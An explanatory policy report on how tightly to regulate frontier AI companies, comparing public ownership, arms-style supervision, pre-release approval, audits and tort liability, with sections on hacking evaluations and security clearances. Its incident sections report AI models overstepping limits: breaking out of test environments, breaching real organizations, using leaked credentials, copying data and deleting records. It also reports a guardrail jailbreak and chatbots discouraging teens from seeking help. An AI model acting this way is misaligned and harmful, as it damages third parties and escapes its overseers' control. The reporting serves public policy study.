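# How Tightly to Regulate AI Companies: From Arms-Industry Supervision to Lawsuits

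## The dispute and the range of proposals

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People disagree, especially in the United States, about how tightly governments should regulate these companies. Some lawmakers, executives and writers want the state to supervise them like weapons makers, with vetted staff, secured sites and official permission to release a product. Others want few rules in advance and would rely on courts to make the companies pay for the harm they cause. Many proposals combine the two approaches, and in 2026 the US government began using some of the stricter tools without a statute written for AI.

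### The companies and the feared harms

According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in developing frontier models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop them, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year, but a law needs a fixed threshold to determine whom it covers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House of Representatives, sets that threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

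Much of the recent alarm concerns misuse, the deliberate use of a model to do damage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had advanced hacking abilities, and federal officials began to intervene in the industry soon afterwards. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that help with biological weapons may be the next such risk.

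Another fear is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of its developer and its user, and people cannot readily stop it. Minor cases of models acting unexpectedly have already occurred. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior, according to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*.

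Another concern is everyday harm to users. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged users from seeking help from parents or professionals. Such claims are hard to prove, because many things affect a person's mental health and the companies often hold the only detailed data on how people use their products. But the victims are identifiable and any harm to them has already happened, whereas an engineered epidemic is still a forecast. People who disagree about how likely such an epidemic is also tend to disagree about what the law should require.

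### Rules before harm, liability after it

A government can set rules that a company must follow before anyone gets hurt, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, or it can hold the company liable for these harms after they occur, which they call ex post. Licensing, the strictest kind of advance rule, forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A bar, for example, needs a liquor license before it can serve alcohol.

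Liability after harm arises mainly under tort law. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. If someone's bonfire burns down a neighbor's fence, the neighbor can sue for the cost of a new one, even though the two have no contract.

Many tort suits depend on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. In *The case for AI liability*, law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) gives the example of a driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have served as well. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow with AI companies, checking for well-established safety practices but not asking whether it was reasonable to build the model in the first place.

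Under strict liability, people are liable for harm they cause no matter how careful they were. Someone whose tiger mauls a person must pay for the injury, however strong the cage was. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, name wild animals and explosives stored in populated areas as standard cases and note that courts hesitate to add new ones.

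The same article uses three hypothetical cases to show how tort law might apply to a frontier developer. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and it escapes and damages millions of machines. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. A criminal builds a worm with a model that its developer released without checking for misuse. In all three, van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that the developer would already be liable for negligence. They add that there is little if any case law on general-purpose models, so nobody knows how courts will define a developer's duty of care.

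Whether to set rules in advance or impose liability after harm occurs depends partly on the kind of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that advance rules are worth more where damage is fast or irreversible, as with an attack on a power grid. But lawmakers must then predict the harm, and they may forbid too much because the technology has so many uses. Liability allows the law to develop from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. The two approaches also differ in who pays first. Developers pay to comply with advance rules and usually pass the cost on to customers, while under liability the victim bears the loss and then has to go to court to recover it.

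Weil's main argument for liability is that it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is. Experts differ enormously on that question, and deciding how strict to make an advance rule requires some agreement. Under liability, companies pay little if the dangers turn out to be small and a lot if they turn out to be large. This is a real advantage, but it assumes that victims can trace their injury to a model and that the company has the money. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt both, and would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to choose. One of the three, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, has also written a qualified defense of negligence law as applied to AI developers. But in a 2026 article excerpted in The ALI Adviser, he calls tort liability inadequate by itself and in some respects "actively perverse", given how heavily society relies on the developers themselves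 to discover the risks.

In practice, advance rules and lawsuits reinforce each other. When a company breaks a safety statute and someone suffers the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. A new advance rule therefore also increases a company's exposure to lawsuits, unless the legislature says otherwise.

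### Six proposals, from tightest to loosest

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill for partial public ownership in June 2026. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would vote those shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for full public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control on the same grounds of safety, security and jobs.

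Supervising AI companies like arms manufacturers would leave them in private hands. In March 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued in the Noahpinion essay *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that AI should be treated as a weapon. American law lets a civilian own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, and Smith expects AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, to become more dangerous than the weapons the law already bans. He argues for state control but does not propose detailed rules.

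Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft. Under his plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside experts would test each model above a set level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this arrangement approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?*, which takes the approval of medicines as its model. They define it by compulsory testing and a regulator's veto that depends on the results. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his plan would apply to his own company, which has since drafted its own bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October 2026 that the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses an imminent risk of killing or seriously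 injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic calls its policies sensible, but Ackerman reads the threshold as permission to hurt up to 50 people at a time.

The FRONTIER Act would require less of companies when they release a model. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It also goes some way toward requiring approval, because it would let the government halt the deployment of a dangerous model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the text and may go ahead without Obernolte.

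Weil comes closest to relying on liability alone, though *The case for AI liability* argues that liability should be the "backbone" of AI policy rather than all of it. It draws an analogy to pollution: a steel mill makes something useful but should still pay for the damage from its smoke. A second paper from the R Street Institute, *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, concedes that leaving AI to the courts would be hard to oppose if courts were expert and efficient and litigants brought only well-founded suits. It argues that American litigation does not work that way.

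A last group would limit developers' liability in court. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for causing death or serious injury to 100 or more people. Anthropic backed a rival bill (Fortune, 2026). Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, explains that a company would lose SB 3444's protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish safety and transparency reports. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more demanding condition. Developers would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse if they volunteered for certification by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, observes in Hyperdimensional's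 *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers all developed under limited liability.

| Approach | What it would mean for a frontier developer | Current advocate | Model industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ownership | The public holds half the shares and votes them | Sen. Bernie Sanders | Public wealth funds, such as those of Norway and Alaska, both built on oil |
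| Arms-style supervision | The state controls who may build, hold and use the product | Noah Smith of Noahpinion | Weapons |
| Approval before release | Compulsory tests, and a government power to block the model | Amodei of Anthropic | Aircraft |
| Published safety plans with audits | Disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Reps. Trahan and Obernolte | Nearest parallel: audited company accounts |
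| Liability alone | Freedom to release, and full payment for harm | Weil | Polluting industries |
| Liability limited by statute | Freedom to release, with protection from some suits | OpenAI, for Illinois SB 3444 | Vaccines and rocket launches, in Ball's comparison |

The table ranks the proposals by how much control a government would have over a company before any harm occurs. The order changes on other measures. Public shareholders could own half of a company without ever testing a model, and strict liability could cost a developer more than an audit would. Some advocates combine several proposals. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece, calls for licensing, independent testing, liability and financial guarantees together. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, suggested in the NDTV report that companies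 facing unlimited liability might ask the government to take them over, so a proposal at the loose end of the range could lead to one at the tight end.

### Defense contractors and gunmakers

A call to regulate AI "like a weapon" is ambiguous because the law treats the makers of guns, tanks and nuclear bombs very differently, and Smith's essay moves between all three.

A defense contractor builds weapons mainly for the US government, which writes the specifications and inspects the work. Before the company can work on a secret program, it needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that it may handle classified information. Employees who see that information need their own clearances, which require a background investigation. The State Department licenses exports of the weapons and of the technical knowledge behind them.

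A maker of civilian guns sells mostly to the public, through dealers. It too needs a federal license, and it must mark each gun with a serial number and keep records. But federal law regulates the product itself very little. In the 1970s Congress barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating firearms, and no federal agency can order the recall of a pistol that fires when dropped. Since 2005 the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has also barred most suits against gunmakers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Some courts rejected such suits independently of the Act because, van der Merwe and colleagues report, judges thought this kind of liability socially undesirable or too hard to administer.

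So the gunmaker belongs near the bottom of the table, and only the defense contractor fits the second row. Frontier developers resemble both. OpenAI, for example, has a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems and also sells its models to the general public. Contractor-style security could protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft by a foreign government. It would do much less to stop a customer with bad intentions, Smith's main concern in the essay.

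### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier models, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states moving ahead without one. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. The federal government has so far tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but a July 2026 amendment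 postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027 at the earliest. The US executive branch also controls model releases informally, which *AI+ Government* (Axios, 2026) calls a "shadow AI policy". An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress calls the result licensing in all but name, and the administration has declined to publish the framework it applies.

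## The argument that AI is a weapon

Smith gives two separate arguments for arms-style control in his Noahpinion essay. One concerns the companies, which he expects to become powerful enough to rival the state. The other concerns their customers, some of whom could use AI agents to kill. In steps, the arguments run as follows:

1. A state must hold a monopoly on force, so that no private group can defeat it.
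2. Frontier AI will become as powerful as the strongest weapons.
3. Therefore no state can leave frontier AI under private control.
4. AI agents will let individuals commit violence on a scale that once took a trained group.
5. The law keeps weapons of that power away from the general public.
6. Therefore the law should treat AI agents as weapons too.

Either argument could hold even if the other failed. A company could become too strong for the state to control without ever selling to the public, and a murderer could misuse a model from a company that obeys every government order.

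### The monopoly on force

Smith reasons that if a private militia could defeat the state, the state could no longer make laws or keep the public safe. One nuclear bomb would not beat the US military, but its owner could destroy a city and the military could not prevent it. The idea of a state monopoly on force goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who limited it to the *legitimate* use of force. A government can therefore decide who may use force while private companies make the weapons, as the United States does with fighter jets. Smith's first step supports public control over how people use a dangerous technology, but leaves open who should own the company that makes it.

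Smith then imagines a company that alone controls an AI far more capable than any human. He argues that its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and that if several companies had such systems, their chief executives would rule as warlords. The scenario assumes that the AI stays under human control. If it did not, handing the company to the government would solve little, since officials could not control the AI either.

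Smith builds on an essay by Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson was responding to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. In a passage quoted by the blogger John Gruber (2026), Thompson argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy the company. He grants that current models are nowhere near that powerful, but Amodei predicts they will be. Thompson concludes that Anthropic must either leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

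Thompson also appeals to democracy, noting that voters elected the president but not Amodei. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. On the talk show TBPN, Thompson said that he had meant to predict how governments would behave, not to endorse it. He wants Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance so that a statute sets the limits instead of an executive.

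That clarification weakens the essay as an argument for regulation, because predicting that governments will seize a technology does not show that they should. The democratic point, that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, still holds. But it does not explain why a company must sell to the armed forces at all, or why officials should choose which models everyone else may buy.

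Palantir's Alex Karp predicts nationalization for a different reason. According to Fortune (2026), he warned at a March 2026 conference that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if Silicon Valley took everyone's white-collar jobs and also let the military down. His forecast depends on public anger rather than on AI's power as a weapon. Karp has a stake in the matter because Palantir sells software to the military.

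The main objection is that state control could concentrate power instead of checking it. Dean Ball, whom Smith's essay quotes at length, accepts that private firms probably should not set policy for the military, but he thinks the government should have responded by canceling Anthropic's contract. By threatening the company's survival, he argues, officials told every business that its property is safe only until the government wants it for national security. Smith replies that the monopoly on force comes before questions of law or property. This reply works only once a company can actually defy the state, and by Thompson's own account none can yet. Until then, tighter state control gives more power to an institution that already has an army. The government can also use AI that remains in private hands. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites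 a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency uses Anthropic's Mythos to conduct cyberattacks.

### Evidence from hacking tests

Both of Smith's arguments depend on what models can do, and the clearest evidence concerns hacking. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI had planted a way into its earlier simulated networks but not into this one. AISI gave each model one goal, to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and no human help.

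| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

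The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings a "floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

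The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider set of problems based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large gain in one generation, though GPT-6 Astra still failed to solve most of the problems.

Ordinary customers get a more restricted product than the one AISI tested. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to bypass its safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. These safeguards reduce the danger, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

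### Attacks on real systems

Models have also attacked real organizations, sometimes by accident. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment in the episode that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

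All four occurred during hacking exercises. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password or similar credential leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, then copied user data in bulk and deleted records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported a separate incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

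Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it called the behavior misaligned because the models had disregarded strong evidence that the targets were real. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and it has given the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack something. The incidents show that these models can damage real systems and that their makers do not always keep them to their intended targets. They are weaker evidence about Smith's angry individual, since the people running the exercises meant no harm.

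Smith suspected in March that governments had not regulated AI agents as weapons because nobody had yet used them that way. But four months earlier, Anthropic had announced that it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Dave Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later attempts to misuse Claude in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biology. The Straits Times reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

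Large-scale, AI-enabled physical violence is still a prediction. Smith imagines a teenager who jailbreaks an AI agent and has it design a lethal virus, then order a sample from a laboratory. He takes the worry from Amodei, who argues that few people have both the wish to kill on that scale and the skill to do it, and that AI could supply the skill. The scenario is possible, but the jailbreak has to work, the design has to be right, and a laboratory has to make the virus and mail it. A law requiring laboratories to screen their orders could stop the plot at the last stage without regulating AI.

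The fourth step is already well supported for computer attacks, but much less so for mass killing. The second step, that frontier AI will match the strongest weapons, still depends on predictions, many of them from people who build AI.

### The nuclear analogy

Amodei has repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons, and both Smith and Thompson take the comparison literally. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept one important part of it, that both technologies depend on scarce inputs. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Governments can therefore limit who builds frontier models.

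The comparison is weaker in other respects. A nuclear power station can run without the processes that produce bomb material, so inspectors can allow nuclear power and forbid those processes. Klyman and Piliero find no such separation in AI, where a system that helps scientists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a poison. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas software can be copied at almost no cost. Users who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply. Governments never had a monopoly on AI either. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two.

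On TBPN, Thompson added an economic difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The US government built the first nuclear weapons itself, but private companies built frontier AI and spend enormous sums on computing. He argues that they can sustain that spending only by selling to everyone. He cites the chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Bob Noyce agreed to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because government orders were too small to support the business. A state that wanted frontier AI to itself would have to replace the revenue from all other customers.

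The ease of copying AI models both strengthens and weakens the case for arms-style rules. A government can't recover every copy of a stolen model the way it can recover a stolen warhead, so there is good reason to guard the weights of the most dangerous models closely. But guarding them does nothing about open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Help Net Security reports that Haigh, citing AISI, puts open-weight models four to six months behind the frontier and expects them to reach hacking ability comparable to Astra's during 2027. If that is right, rules that bind only the leading American companies would delay the spread of such abilities by months. The delay would still be useful if organizations used it to repair their systems.

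### Cars and electricity

Smith also considers comparing AI to cars. A driver can commit mass murder by steering into a crowd, yet the public may own cars because controlling them like guns would devastate the economy. He accepts that keeping AI agents from ordinary people would also sacrifice large gains in productivity. That concession creates an exception to his fifth step for dangerous things that are useful enough, and the central dispute is whether AI qualifies.

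Electricity has even more uses than cars do. Utilities supply it without asking what each customer will do with it, and safety law focuses on wiring and appliances. A similar approach to AI would leave the underlying models mostly alone and regulate products built on them, such as medical software or trading systems.

The comparisons to electricity and cars suit most uses of AI, such as writing code or drafting letters, but not the few that could cause harm on a very large scale. Unlike electricity, AI might show a customer how to attack a hospital's computers, or even carry out the attack itself. A car attack can kill dozens of people, while Smith fears a virus that kills millions. Restricting only the most dangerous uses would be ideal, but the same skill is often useful to both attackers and defenders. A security team may need a model to show that a software flaw is real before the team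 can fix it, and a criminal could use the same demonstration to break in.

### Marketing and Sacks's charge of inconsistency

A company that calls its product frighteningly powerful is also advertising it, and it may also gain if the rules it asks for cost more than new competitors can afford. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, accuses Anthropic of seeking such rules through "fear-mongering". In *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, Newcomer and Dotan (2026) reply that Anthropic's founders had worried about safety from the start. They add that its proposed rules would spare small firms by covering only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. In Stratechery, Thompson saw reasons to doubt Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too dangerous to release, but added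 that the claim would raise deeper concerns if true.

Independent tests are better evidence against the marketing charge than any judgment about sincerity. AISI sells no models, and it had expected Zero Energy to hold out much longer. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and urges the United States to speed up its use of AI in cyber offense and defense. It warrants more caution because Booz Allen is a defense contractor that sells cyber services.

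Sacks repeated his accusation of fear-mongering on June 11, 2026, and two days later he used Anthropic's own warnings against it. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a consumer version of Mythos with guardrails against hacking, and a partner had found a way around them. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives Sacks's account that the government asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could not credibly dismiss a flaw that let the public use one. In his post, quoted by Reece (2026), he called Anthropic's reaction "very much at odds with their branding".

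Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow. It said the bypass amounted to asking the model to read code and identify weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had seen the partner's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The security expert Alex Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

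Sacks's argument has force against Anthropic. A company that asks for strict rules should expect them to hurt it at times, and Siegler (2026), in *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*, saw a double standard in Anthropic's complaint, though he thought the company had a point about the flaw. But Amodei could consistently support blocking models that fail set tests, as his plan would, and object to an order based on other grounds.

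The argument also applies only to Anthropic. The company's past statements cannot prove that Mythos is a weapon or justify restrictions on companies that never made them. If the problem is the ability to hack, the rule should cover every model that has it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had already found that recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models, yet Siegler noted that the administration did not seem eager to regulate anyone else. Anthropic's defense is also incomplete, because a flaw that several models share could be a reason to worry about all of them. Sacks called the company's warnings fear-mongering on a Thursday and relied on them that Saturday, though he could answer that he was only holding Anthropic to its own description.

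### If AI is only a dangerous dual-use technology

A weaker claim is easier to defend: even if AI never rivals an army, it is already a dual-use technology, with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's proposal rests on a similar claim, since it asks governments to regulate frontier models at least as seriously as cars, airplanes and drugs.

The weaker claim is enough to support many measures. Governments could require tests before release, as Amodei proposes. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the rules for dangerous biological research, with risk assessments in secure facilities. Developers could check the identity of customers who want the most sensitive hacking or biology functions, and give vetted defenders more access than other customers. Export limits could also be reasonable, because governments already restrict many civilian goods with military uses. Courts could still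 make companies pay for the harm they cause.

It doesn't follow that the state should own AI companies, or that they must serve the military on whatever terms it sets. Both conclusions need the stronger claim that a private company could otherwise escape the state's control. It also doesn't follow that the public should be banned from using AI, because the benefits to millions of ordinary users count against a ban. If the stronger claim were true, though, the kind of supervision that defense contractors accept might be too mild, because the law does not license civilians to own nuclear bombs, no matter how secure their premises are.

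The weaker claim supports some security rules more strongly than others. If a model can break into a company's network for $168, its weights are worth stealing, whether or not anyone calls the model a weapon. This justifies strong protection for the weights of the most capable models and background checks on employees who could copy them, but it gives much less reason to vet other employees.

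## Secured sites and vetted staff

The National Industrial Security Program, created in 1993, protects the secrets the US government shares with private companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs most of it. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities and an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts. A law requiring frontier AI developers to guard their model weights like weapon designs could build on this program, though several parts of it suit those companies poorly.

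### How a contractor gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it and show that the work requires access to classified information. Jones describes the next steps in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, written for a job site that serves cleared workers. The company has 20 days to file its ownership charts and other forms, and 45 days to submit fingerprints and investigation requests for its key managers. DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 of these packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete. In fiscal year 2025 it issued 1,132 facility clearances.

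The company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of integrity. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who watches for insider threats need personal clearances. DCSA decides which other influential people need one, and these may include an investor with a veto on the board.

Foreign ownership can stop the process. The company lists its foreign owners, contracts and other ties on a form. If a foreigner could influence its decisions, the company must agree to safeguards such as independent directors and a security committee. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), written for the Pentagon, found that the ownership review commonly takes 40 weeks or more. MITRE relied on the accounts of contractors, who have an interest in a lighter process. DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance,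 but its plan released in June (DCSA, 2026) set a target of 14 days for 90% of clearance and ownership reviews and 30 days for the rest.

A cleared company needs a separate approval to store classified information on its own premises. An industry representative told the program's advisory committee in March that accrediting a facility takes 12 to 18 months (NISPPAC, 2026).

For an employee's clearance, an investigator checks the person's background and an adjudicator then decides. ClearanceJobs reports DCSA's latest average times for contractors' employees, in days:

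| Clearance | Opening the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

These averages cover all cases, while older figures usually left out the slowest tenth. On that older measure, the government-wide *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret. In a separate audit, GAO found that 86% of the timing data it analyzed was inaccurate and that many reports from 2020 to 2024 had understated the wait. It is therefore hard to tell whether the process is getting slower. A Pentagon official told NISPPAC that 98% of cases end favorably. Checks continue after clearance, and ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA stopped requesting periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 as it moved to continuous vetting. DCSA now continuously vets about 984,000 industry workers.

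DCSA generally aims to inspect each facility every 12 to 18 months. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025 and recorded 815 security violations, most of which the contractors had reported themselves. A typical violation is a spill, in which classified data ends up on an unclassified computer. DCSA has 479 people for this work, and Jones estimates that it reaches about half of the facilities that need a yearly assessment. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses.

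If a contractor doesn't meet security requirements, DCSA can invalidate its clearance, which bars it from new classified contracts, or revoke the clearance. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA invalidated 24 clearances and revoked none. It also rated more than 99% of reviewed facilities satisfactory or better, so the low numbers may reflect good compliance, but they could also reflect the government's reluctance to cut off its own suppliers.

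### Applying the steps to a frontier developer

The program protects the government's secrets, but a frontier model belongs to the company that trained it. A developer without classified work has no sponsor, so it could not complete the first step. OpenAI does classified work, but a clearance for that work would not by itself cover the weights of the models it sells to the public. Officials could not simply classify those weights, because classification normally applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Congress would probably have to create a new ground for clearance.

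Reporting foreign ties would be more work for a developer than for a maker of submarine parts. The ownership form includes a question about any agreements with foreign persons, and an industry representative told NISPPAC that answering this one question takes months of internal coordination, much of it on irrelevant commercial deals. A developer with customers all over the world would have a very long list of agreements to report. DCSA could narrow the question, as industry has asked it to.

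Inspecting a handful of developers would take few visits, but the inspectors would need new skills. MITRE describes a program built for paper documents in fixed buildings, while developers keep their model weights on computers in large data centers, often alongside systems that serve the public.

Losing a clearance would also hurt a developer much less than it hurts an arms maker. In *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, Dubach puts the government's share of revenue at 92.5% for Lockheed Martin, 5% for OpenAI and 2% for Anthropic. A company that earns at least 95% of its revenue elsewhere could give up classified work and stay in business. A security law for frontier developers would therefore need a stronger penalty, such as fines or an order to suspend operations.

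### How secure model weights should be

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In 2024 RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published a scale of five security levels (SL) for model weights. It defined each level by the strongest attacker that the defenses should stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers working opportunistically, alone or in small groups
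- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies

Developers have claimed much less than SL5. In 2024, Google DeepMind rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its protection of model weights against criminals and corporate spies, but did not claim it could stop a state that targeted it specifically. These statements are now dated, and outsiders can rarely check them.

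Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for something close to SL5 in his June 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He wanted data centers with no outside network connection and the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in SCIFs, rooms built to keep out eavesdroppers, under strict vetting and constant monitoring. He wanted equally strict security where finished models run, which would make it very hard to sell access to them over the internet.

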